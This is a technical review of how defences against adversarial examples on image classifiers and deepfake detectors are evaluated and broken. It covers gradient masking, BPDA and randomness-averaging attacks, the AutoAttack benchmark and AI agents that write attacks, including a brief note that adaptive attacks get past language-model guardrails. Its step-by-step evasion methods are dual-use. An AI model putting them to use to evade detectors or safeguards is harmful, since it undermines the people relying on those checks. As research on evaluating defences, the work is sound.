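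| Li, inner layers | series of linear classifiers on inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms at the first stage | not tested |
| Grosse, statistical test | compares a whole set of images with natural ones | missed sets of 100 | not tested |
| Feinman, density | compares last hidden layer with training images | caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | distortion 3.81 |
| Feinman, dropout | measures variation under dropout | 75% caught; CIFAR-10: 95% | distortion 3.68; CIFAR-10: 1.1 |
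| Li, blur | blurs the image before classifying it | 80% of weak attacks undone | no increase in distortion |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. The developers had overestimated them partly because they had often tested against weaker attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images made with FGSM or another simple method, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the images made with their attack. It also rejected 28% of natural images, a rate few owners would accept. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 1% of natural inputs, because a detector can have high overall accuracy and still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

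By the paper's count, five detectors gave no extra protection against the white-box attacker, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets. This tally does not quite match the dropout result. The dropout detector raised the required distortion about fivefold on CIFAR-10, and the paper calls it the only one not completely broken. But no detector forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

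Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of each digit are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the natural and attacked images.

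### The order of the tests

Carlini and Wagner test the unaware attacker first, the white-box attacker second, and the surrogate attacker last. If the unaware attacker succeeds, better-informed attackers can run the same attack, so the detector fails against all three. If the white-box attacker fails, an attacker who knows less must fail too. The surrogate test can therefore add information only if the unaware attacker fails and the white-box attacker succeeds.

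The first inference holds only if the later attackers know at least as much about the classifier as the unaware attacker. They do when the detector is separate, because the surrogate attacker has the classifier's weights. If the classifier and detector are a single model, the surrogate attacker may not have its weights, while the unaware attacker had an undefended network to work on. The half-split test avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't get the weights in the undefended baseline either.

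The second inference is true of the best possible attacks, but a tester sees only the results of attacks that someone has tried. The first white-box attack on the dropout detector got at most 40% of its images past it, while images later made with the second method on a surrogate succeeded 90% of the time on MNIST. A tester who had only the first attack and took 40% as the limit would have concluded that hiding the weights could only make the detector safer.

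For this reason, the surrogate test is also worth running when a white-box attack fails. Carlini and colleagues included it in their 2019 checklist. They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which the transfer attack succeeds and the white-box attack fails. Each such image proves that the white-box attack missed an adversarial example. As surrogates, they suggest a model as close to the target as possible, the same model without its defence, an adversarially trained model, and several models at once. The undefended model is useful because attacks on it run smoothly and can produce very confident wrong answers, which transfer better.

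Transfer attacks can be weak too. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises a defence paper for treating transfer from an independently trained copy as the strongest attack available without the weights. Transfer attacks often need much larger changes to the input than white-box attacks do, and query attacks on the target itself would have been a better check.

Carlini and Wagner first tested against an attacker unaware of the detector. They did this only to show that some detectors failed even then, but later researchers cited the paper to justify testing against no other attacker. By 2019 Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made their purpose clear and asked people to stop using the paper this way.

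### Surrogate and white-box attacks in papers from 2026

*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all three attackers. MAPE is a network that estimates the attacker's change to an image and subtracts it before the image reaches the classifier. It corrects images instead of rejecting them as a detector would, but the attacker still has to get past two models. In the table below, the unaware attacker used the undefended classifier, and the near-white-box attacker trained copies of the classifier and the defence from different starting weights. All three attackers used iterated FGSM with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255 on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

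| Defence | No attack | Unaware | Near-white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.37% | 0.03% | 3.39% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 58.39% | 61.86% | 29.22% | 15.42% |
| Rebuilding the image from random pixels | 66.17% | 66.67% | 45.62% | 4.49% |
| An earlier denoising network | 72.41% | 69.68% | 40.81% | 0.05% |
| MAPE | 74.86% | 71.45% | 54.42% | 0.11% |

MAPE has the highest accuracy against the unaware and near-white-box attackers and almost none against the white-box attacker. Adversarial training beats only the undefended classifier against the near-white-box attacker, but it has the highest accuracy against the white-box attacker. An owner who expects the weights to leak should therefore choose a different defence from an owner who doesn't. Results against the unaware attacker are little help with either choice, and two of the defences scored higher on that attacker's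 images than on unaltered ones.

The abstract of *MAPE* gives an average of over 71.5% for Mini-ImageNet, from tests with surrogates that did not include the defence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the collapse under white-box attack and describe it as common among defences of this kind. They attribute the better near-white-box result to the variety in MAPE's training, which should make two trained copies less alike. If they are right, attacking several copies at once might lower the 54.42% considerably, as the same method lowered the result for Gmail's file classifier.

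Their results also show how much the second step depends on the attack. Under white-box FGSM, MAPE kept 21.98% accuracy and adversarial training 21.37%, so a tester who used only FGSM would have rated the two defences about equal. Another defence, which blends each input with other images, kept 29.46% under FGSM but 0.00% under the iterated attack.

*What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) tests a filter that protects a detector of deceptive designs from altered samples. The filter caught 90.98% of samples from an attacker who did not try to evade it. When the attacker prepared changes on three surrogate image networks, 19.6% of samples got past the filter but only 8.4% also misled the detector, so the bypass rate alone would overstate the damage. A white-box attacker could optimise for both goals directly, as Carlini and Wagner did with G.

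In a transfer test of *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, the detector used features from a ResNet-18, and the attacked images were generated against several other classifiers. The detector did very well, but the images were made only to fool those classifiers, not to evade the detector. The test is therefore closer to Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker than to their surrogate attacker. The term "transfer attack" doesn't specify whether the surrogate included the defence.

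*Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of machine learning in particle physics, started with white-box attacks and then switched to attacks using copies of the network, repeatedly retrained with the same architecture and settings but random starting weights. One reason it gives is that networks that withstand white-box attacks are very hard to build, but that would justify dropping any test that a defence fails. The other is that the "attacker" stands for errors in the physicists' simulations, which would not be tailored to one network's weights. This is a good reason because it concerns the threat that the test should represent.

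*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports only white-box attacks. Its detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained on images that fool the original and are also hard for the copy. The detector rejects an image if it gives a low probability to the class that the original chose. On three datasets, 51% to 58% of the images that fooled the classifier in joint attacks with a budget of 8/255 also got past the detector. For four older detectors, each under an attack aimed at it, the figure was 97% to 100%. The new detector rejected about 5% of natural images. By Carlini and Wagner's reasoning, a surrogate test would be informative here because the white-box attacker succeeds often but not always. The white-box result holds without that test, but we don't know how much an owner would gain by hiding the detector's weights.

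Three of their attacks gave almost the same result, but this offers little reassurance because all three follow gradients under the same ℓ∞ limit. A fourth attack, with a Euclidean limit of 3.0, got about 95% of its images past the detector on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Image size may explain much of this difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, and a limit of 3.0 allows a much larger change. At the usual STL-10 size of 96 by 96 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is stricter.

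## Published defences attacked again with full knowledge

Most published white-box accuracies come from the people who designed the defence. They are upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy and can be far above it. In two large re-tests, researchers attacked defences from leading conferences under the conditions set by the original papers, and most of the claimed protection disappeared.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The attacks did not reduce the accuracy of the other two, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method, below what their designers had claimed.

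Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of twelve of them confirmed the results. Almost every new defence paper by then included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017, but these attacks were still too weak. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showing that adaptive attacks can also get past most existing language-model guardrails.

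### How a defence can hide its gradients

The two-feature classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM can also illustrate gradient masking. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂, and the malicious input (0.6, 0.7) scores 0.5. Suppose the owner rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. A tiny change to the input no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input. But the altered input (0.4, 0.9) still scores −0.1 and passes as harmless, even though these attacks can no longer find it.

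An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it. A rounded input is close to the original, so the attacker can treat rounding as a step that changes nothing when calculating the gradient. The gradient of the score is then (2, −1) again, and FGSM leads to (0.4, 0.9). For a classifier f that receives a processed input g(x), where g(x) is close to x, the attacker uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

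Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g changes the input a lot, the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves like g and take the gradient from that. The attacker still runs the real g to get the classifier's output. Using the smooth function for the output as well made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another.

Defences can also mask gradients without steps like rounding. Some randomly change the input or the network, so a gradient calculated for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Others pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

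### Thermometer encoding, from 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not those from 0.7 to 1. The code stays the same until the pixel crosses a threshold, so the network has no useful gradient with respect to the pixel. The designers therefore wrote their own attack for encoded images. They used it to train and test the network, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

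Their own transfer test contradicted this figure. Images generated against an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack had missed many adversarial examples.

To compute a gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, max(x − k/10, 0) for the k-th threshold. For a pixel of 0.66, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. Turning every positive value into 1 recovers the original code, so the ramps are similar enough to the code for their slope to guide the attack. Under this attack, the classifier was 30% accurate.

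In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. The attack used in training had been too weak. The encoding alone had appeared to give 50% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 0%.

### Randomness, long computations and sudden jumps

Another of the nine defences randomly resizes each ImageNet photograph and pads its edges before classifying it. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these random patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. The resulting image changes fooled the network with those patterns but not with new ones. The designers dismissed a search over many more patterns as "computationally impossible".

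The attacker does not need to try every pattern. If t is a random transformation of the input, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side from a few new draws at each step. Athalye and colleagues did this and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten trials. Ten draws per step were also enough to reach 0% accuracy against a different defence, which randomly switches off units in the network.

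One group of defences crops, compresses or partly rebuilds photographs before classifying them. Some of these steps are random and also have no gradient. The designers reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest versions. An attack that combined two methods, averaging over the randomness and substituting other gradients for the missing ones, reduced this to 0%.

When a defence runs a long search, the attacker can skip the search in the gradient calculation, as with rounding, or look only at inputs that the search would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues tried both on Defense-GAN, which rebuilds a digit with a neural network trained to generate digits and then classifies the result. They first found adversarial examples among the digits the generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged and have 0% accuracy, but the real version rebuilds them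 imperfectly, so they may no longer fool the classifier. Their second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partly.

A network can also have a gradient that is correct but useless. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A very small change to the image can alter which outputs survive and make the prediction jump, so the gradient at one point tells the attacker little about points nearby. Tramèr and colleagues instead measured the loss at 20,000 slightly altered versions of the image. They used the differences to estimate the overall slope, in effect by averaging

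[L(x + σu) − L(x)] · u / σ

over random directions u, where σ sets the size of the alterations. With 100 steps of PGD, this takes about two million evaluations per image. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 50.0% to 0.16%.

### An ensemble that only needed a longer attack

Inflated accuracy figures don't always come from gradient masking. One of the thirteen defences combines several networks trained to make different predictions, in the hope that no single change to an image will fool them all. Its gradients were not masked, and its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

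The designers had run several attacks, but these were close variants of each other. Each took only ten steps, and each step was a tenth of the maximum allowed change, so a pixel could reach that maximum only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. A newer attack then fooled the ensemble on all the remaining images. The designers could have found most of this drop by changing the step size and the number of steps.

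An attack can also fail because its loss is poorly chosen, even if it maximises that loss perfectly. One defence has a detector for each class and rejects an image if the predicted class's detector gives it a low score. The designers tried to fool all the detectors at once, although only one matters for any given image. Suppose a detector accepts scores above zero, and the attack maximises the sum of three detectors' scores. An image with scores of 5, 5 and −1 has a higher sum than one with scores of 0, 0 and 1, but if the third detector is the one for the predicted class, the defence rejects the first image and accepts the second. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class separately, using only that class's detector, and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

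The table compares claimed accuracies with those after the new attacks. Budgets differ between rows.

| Defence | Claimed | After re-attack | Main fault in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | poor gradients |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% | a few fixed random patterns |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | gradients useful only very close to the image |
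| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | too few steps, too small |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | no attack designed for the defence |
| Blending with other images, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | averaged finished attacks, not gradients |
| One detector per class | 30% | 11% | tried to fool every detector |

The blending defence kept 43.9% accuracy, but its network alone kept 42.5%, so almost all the remaining protection came from adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that any of these ideas is worthless, and some might help in another form, but the designers' tests did not show that they helped.

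### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack should find at least as much, so it has probably got stuck |
| An attack without the weights does better than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker could have run the same attack |
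| An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A directed search should beat guessing |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

The error-correcting ensemble in the table showed a form of the third sign. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier that sees only grey squares can't get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes, so the attack must have been failing.

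One defence for speech recognition compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript, and rejects the recording if they disagree. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, but these sometimes failed even with no limit on how much the recording could be changed. This led Tramèr and colleagues to find a fault in the test. After correcting several details, they succeeded every time. The median change was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the defence.

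Software can check for some of these signs. *Auto-ART* compares white-box and black-box results before its main tests, with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference. If that means 15 points of accuracy, thermometer encoding would have passed this check, because the transfer attack beat the white-box attack by only 13 points. A tester should investigate any such gap that is too large to be chance.

Passing all five checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may miss some cases of masking, and a search can also fall short because it stops too early. That was partly why the MNIST challenge network's score kept falling as attackers added starting points.

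### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid faults like these without requiring testers to tune anything. The first of its four attacks, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

The second attack, APGD-DLR, uses the same search with a different loss. For raw class scores z, the basic form is

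DLR = −(z_true − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.4. The usual loss depends on the network's confidence in the true class, which at scores of 1,000, 800 and 500 is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient vanishes. A network can therefore mask its gradients just by producing very large scores, and the DLR loss prevents this.

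The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth is the Square Attack, which did well on the MNIST challenge network. It uses no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking that affects the other three.

In a small demonstration in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network that classified 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of the 46, and APGD-DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27. Together, the attacks left 26 correct, or 52% of the 50 images, while a simple PGD attack had left 58%.

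The RobustBench leaderboard generally accepts only networks that have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the most obvious sources of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, and want each entry to show the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Unaltered images | Under attack |
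|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best ImageNet network | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the same two networks first. The best CIFAR-10 score in late 2020 was 65.87%, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, so the record has risen by about 8 points. Higher figures exist outside the leaderboard, such as the 76.63% reported for a randomised defence described earlier, which the leaderboard's rule against randomness excludes.

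A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It only partly succeeded on two of the four, which their own attacks broke completely. The late-2020 leaderboard listed a k-Winners-Take-All network at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.16% under their attack, although the two figures may be for different networks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness for a defence similar to those AutoAttack was designed for than for a new kind of defence.

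### What a cheaper test does to the score

AutoAttack is slow on large networks, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and leaves out FAB. Its author, Kai Wang, estimates that these changes raise scores by about 0.5 points relative to the leaderboard. On ImageNet, Wang used 5,000 images, which may not be the ones RobustBench uses.

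| Network | Leaderboard | Cheaper test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ranked 1st | 73.71% | 74.1% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 5th | 70.69% | 71.3% | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 9th | 67.73% | 67.7% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 43rd | 57.61% | 58.0% | +0.4 |
| ImageNet, ranked 1st | 59.68% | 58.3% | −1.4 |
| ImageNet, ranked 6th | 58.22% | 58.5% | +0.3 |
| ImageNet, ranked 16th | 49.46% | 48.1% | −1.4 |
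| ImageNet, ranked 26th | 34.40% | 33.0% | −1.4 |

The differences in the table combine the effects of a shorter attack and a different selection of images. The shorter attack tends to raise the score because it misses some images that a longer one would have changed successfully, while the selection of images can move the score either way. For a network with about 74% robust accuracy, scores on a random quarter of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points around the full score, which is larger than any of the CIFAR-10 differences in the table. The lower ImageNet scores probably also come from the choice of images, since a weaker attack should not lower them. A tester would have to run both attacks on the same images to isolate the effect of the shorter one.

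Half a point can matter near the top of the leaderboard, where 0.61 points separate the first two CIFAR-10 networks. Researchers who use a test that takes less compute should rerun it on the older networks they compare with, as Wang did.

The test is therefore the same for every network but may not be equally hard for each. Wang's defence replaces a network's final layer and raises the top CIFAR-10 network's score from 74.1% to 76.4%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer masks gradients and makes predictions change abruptly. Wang therefore attacked two surrogates, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and added the Square Attack. The 2.3-point gain is real only if these attacks come about as close to the worst case for the new network as the standard attacks do for the original.

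### Proven lower bounds

Testers can avoid relying on the strength of an attack by proving that no attack can succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the answer. It bounds the worst case from below:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Without rounding, an attack with a budget of ε can lower the two-feature classifier's score by at most 3ε. The malicious input's score is 0.5, so a budget of 0.15 can't lower it below 0.05. This proves that no attack within that budget can change the input's classification.

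For neural networks, a simple method calculates the range of values each unit can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. The result can be too pessimistic. Take a network with the score

s = 0.6 − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁),

which assigns an input to its true class if s is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.5) with a budget of 0.2, each of the two units can range from 0 to 0.4. Adding the worst cases gives a lowest score of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the method cannot certify the input. But the units can never both be positive, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs. The true lowest score is 0.2, and no attack within the budget can succeed.

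An input can therefore resist every known attack without being proven robust, and the share of such inputs is the gap between the two bounds. For the provably defended MNIST network mentioned earlier, the gap was only 0.64 percentage points. The leaderboard's robust accuracies are only upper bounds, so the worst-case accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network could be lower than its listed 73.71% by an unknown amount.

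Randomness, which often only masks gradients, can also provide a proof. Croce and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defence with provable guarantees. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

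R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where R is a Euclidean length and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The owner has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. It also covers much less than the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 budget, which allows changes with a length of up to about 1.7.

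### Attacks written by AI agents

Re-testing a defence by hand takes expert time, and there are far more defences than experts willing to check them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work. It included 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, mostly in the original researchers' code, along with 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. Each agent received the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and had to alter the images. A defence counted as broken if accuracy on the altered images was less than half that on the originals.

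Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but far fewer of the other 51. The paper gives that second number as 9 in a chart caption, but as 6 in the text and in a breakdown of the agent's progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, broke fewer of the simplified defences (13) but more of the other 51 (11).

An agent with perfect attacks would probably not reach 51 under this rule, because the collection includes defences that work. One of them is TRADES, a 2019 form of adversarial training. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a TRADES network with 84.92% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 53.08% under attack. Half of 84.92% is about 42%, so even the best known attack on that network would count as a failure.

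Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came before it had a working attack. It turned 31 of the 51 implementations into programs that take an image and return class probabilities, and got gradients from 22 of them. FGSM worked on 13 and the full iterated attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

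These results are a poor guide to current agents, which use much stronger models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could fully evaluate a defence, they were discussing tools like AutoAttack, which run the same attacks every time. An agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, as they recommend human testers do.

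## Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images label a picture as real or generated. People who create fake social media profiles or spread invented news photographs are obvious attackers. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) attacks a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published the same year. It is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Wang and colleagues trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half generated by ProGAN, and found that it also recognised images from ten other generators.

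### What an AUC means under attack

A detector gives each image a score, and its owner picks a cut-off above which an image counts as generated. Carlini and Farid mostly report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

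The Wang detector's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 on most unaltered images. Carlini and Farid, who had full access to the network, altered only the generated images.

| What the attacker changed | AUC after the attack |
|---|---|
| The lowest-order bit of the pixel values | 0.0005 |
| A patch covering 1% of the image | 0.085 |
| The generator's input | 0.17 |

Changing the lowest-order bit moves a pixel value by one step out of 255, which nobody can see. The patch is visible, but the same patch works on any image, so the attacker has to compute it only once. The attack on the generator's input doesn't alter the finished picture. StyleGAN, the generator in that test, takes one input for broad features such as pose and another for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid found a single value for the detail input that gave most of the resulting faces a low score, and the faces still looked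 like photographs.

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually gives real images higher scores than generated ones. At 0.0005, the generated image gets the higher score in only one of every 2,000 random pairs. Reversing the detector's answers wouldn't fix this, because it would then get almost every unaltered image wrong.

A detector can keep a high AUC after an attack and still miss every generated image. Suppose the owner sets the cut-off so that 5% of real photographs cause false alarms, and the attacker lowers every generated image's score to just below it. All of them pass as real, but each still scores higher than 95% of real photographs, so the AUC is 0.95. Carlini and Farid found a milder form of this. At a cut-off with 5% false alarms, nearly all generated images passed after changes to less than 11% of their pixels. A similar attack on 40% of the pixels still left an AUC of 0.27.

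### A poor surrogate that worked

The owner of a detector may keep it private, so Carlini and Farid also ran a "black-box" attack, without access to the target detector. As a surrogate, they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same general type as the target, on ProGAN images and the real photographs that ProGAN's developers had used. The surrogate's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the target. They changed the images' pixel values by at most one step until the surrogate's AUC fell to 0.003. On the same altered images, the target's AUC fell to 0.22.

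This attacker knew that a detector was in use, that it was a neural network trained on real and generated images, and which generator had produced the generated ones. The attacker did not have the target's weights, use its architecture or see its outputs. Unlike the target, the attacker's surrogate model was not pretrained on ImageNet, and its training images were not blurred or compressed. This transfer attacker knew much less than a near-white-box attacker would.

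A surrogate can be worse at detection than its target and still have useful gradients. In the white-box test, changes with a Euclidean length of 0.1 cut the Wang detector's detection rate to 0.1%. By comparison, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one intensity level gives a length of about 1.5. The detector was so easy to fool that an attack could succeed even with a small cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. The margin for error was smaller in practice because the attack tried to change as few pixels as possible.

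The target and surrogate networks may have relied on the same traces. Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the target and found a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected a compression flaw in the training data but did not confirm it. If they were right, a surrogate trained on similar images could have learned the same flaw. The surrogate's low AUC is not as bad as it looks, because the comparison used images from StyleGAN, and neither network was trained on StyleGAN images.

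### Seven detectors and three kinds of attack

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors, including the Wang design, in *RAID*, a benchmark they have since revised. Their images come from D³, a dataset that pairs photographs from the web with pictures that four newer generators made from the photographs' captions. The published Wang detector did no better than chance on these images, with an AUC of 0.46. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore retrained four of the seven detectors on D³ and kept the published weights of the other three. Retraining raised the Wang detector's AUC to 0.99.

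Each detector was attacked directly, through one of the other six, and through all six others together (an ensemble attack). All the attacks used ten steps of PGD, with perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

The table gives results for attacks on two detectors retrained on D³, the Wang detector and one by Ojha and colleagues. The Ojha detector feeds features from CLIP, a public transformer network trained to match images with captions, into a single linear classifier. Each cell gives the AUC under attack, then the drop as a percentage of the AUC without an attack.

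| Attack computed on | Wang, 16/255 | Wang, 32/255 | Ojha, 16/255 | Ojha, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.00, 100% | 0.00, 100% | 0.00, 100% | 0.00, 100% |
| Wang (convolutional) | – | – | 0.84, 7.3% | 0.77, 14.7% |
| Corvi (convolutional) | 0.01, 99.3% | 0.00, 100% | 0.82, 9.9% | 0.70, 23.4% |
| Chen (convolutional, ConvNeXt) | 0.95, 3.6% | 0.94, 4.3% | 0.88, 3.4% | 0.86, 4.9% |
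| Cavia (convolutional, 9 × 9 patches) | 0.94, 4.2% | 0.92, 6.0% | 0.87, 4.3% | 0.87, 4.0% |
| Ojha (CLIP) | 0.93, 5.5% | 0.90, 8.5% | – | – |
| Chen (CLIP) | 0.94, 4.3% | 0.92, 6.3% | 0.08, 91.6% | 0.03, 97.1% |
| Koutlis (CLIP) | 0.94, 3.8% | 0.93, 5.2% | 0.20, 77.6% | 0.22, 75.4% |
| All six others | 0.26, 73.5% | 0.04, 95.8% | 0.12, 86.5% | 0.10, 88.9% |

The percentage that Eddoubi and colleagues call an attack success rate is the drop in a detector's score, not a share of images. A detector that falls from 0.99 to 0.5, a drop of 49%, does no better than guessing, so a drop of 73.5% means that the ranking has largely reversed.

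They also attacked the real images to make them look generated, which lowers the AUC further than attacking the generated images alone. Suppose a generated image scores 0.8 and a real one 0.3, and an attack can move any score by 0.3. If the attacker alters only the generated image, its score falls to 0.5, still above the real one's. If the attacker alters both, the scores become 0.5 and 0.6, and the order reverses. Someone who only wants to pass off generated images as real would therefore lower the AUC less than the table suggests.

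For each target, one or two surrogates worked very well and the rest hardly at all. An attacker who picked one of the six at random would lower the Wang detector's AUC by 20% on average at 16/255, and the Ojha detector's by 32%. The ensemble lowered them by 73.5% and 86.5%. The best single surrogate did better still, by about 26 points against the Wang detector and 5 against the Ojha detector, probably because the ensemble's changes had to work on six networks at once. The ensemble is therefore the better choice unless the attacker knows which detector is most like the target and can use that one alone.

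A larger perturbation budget makes it easier to fool every detector in the ensemble at once. Attacks crafted against the ensemble lowered the Wang detector's AUC only to 0.45 at 8/255, but to 0.26 at 16/255 and 0.04 at 32/255. Attacks crafted against the Corvi detector alone lowered it to 0.01 at 8/255.

### Why attacks stay within a family

Training data doesn't explain how well attacks transfer between detectors. The Wang, Corvi and Ojha detectors were all trained on D³, but attacks computed on Wang and Corvi barely affected Ojha. The Chen and Koutlis detectors that use CLIP kept their published weights, yet attacks computed on them worked very well against Ojha.

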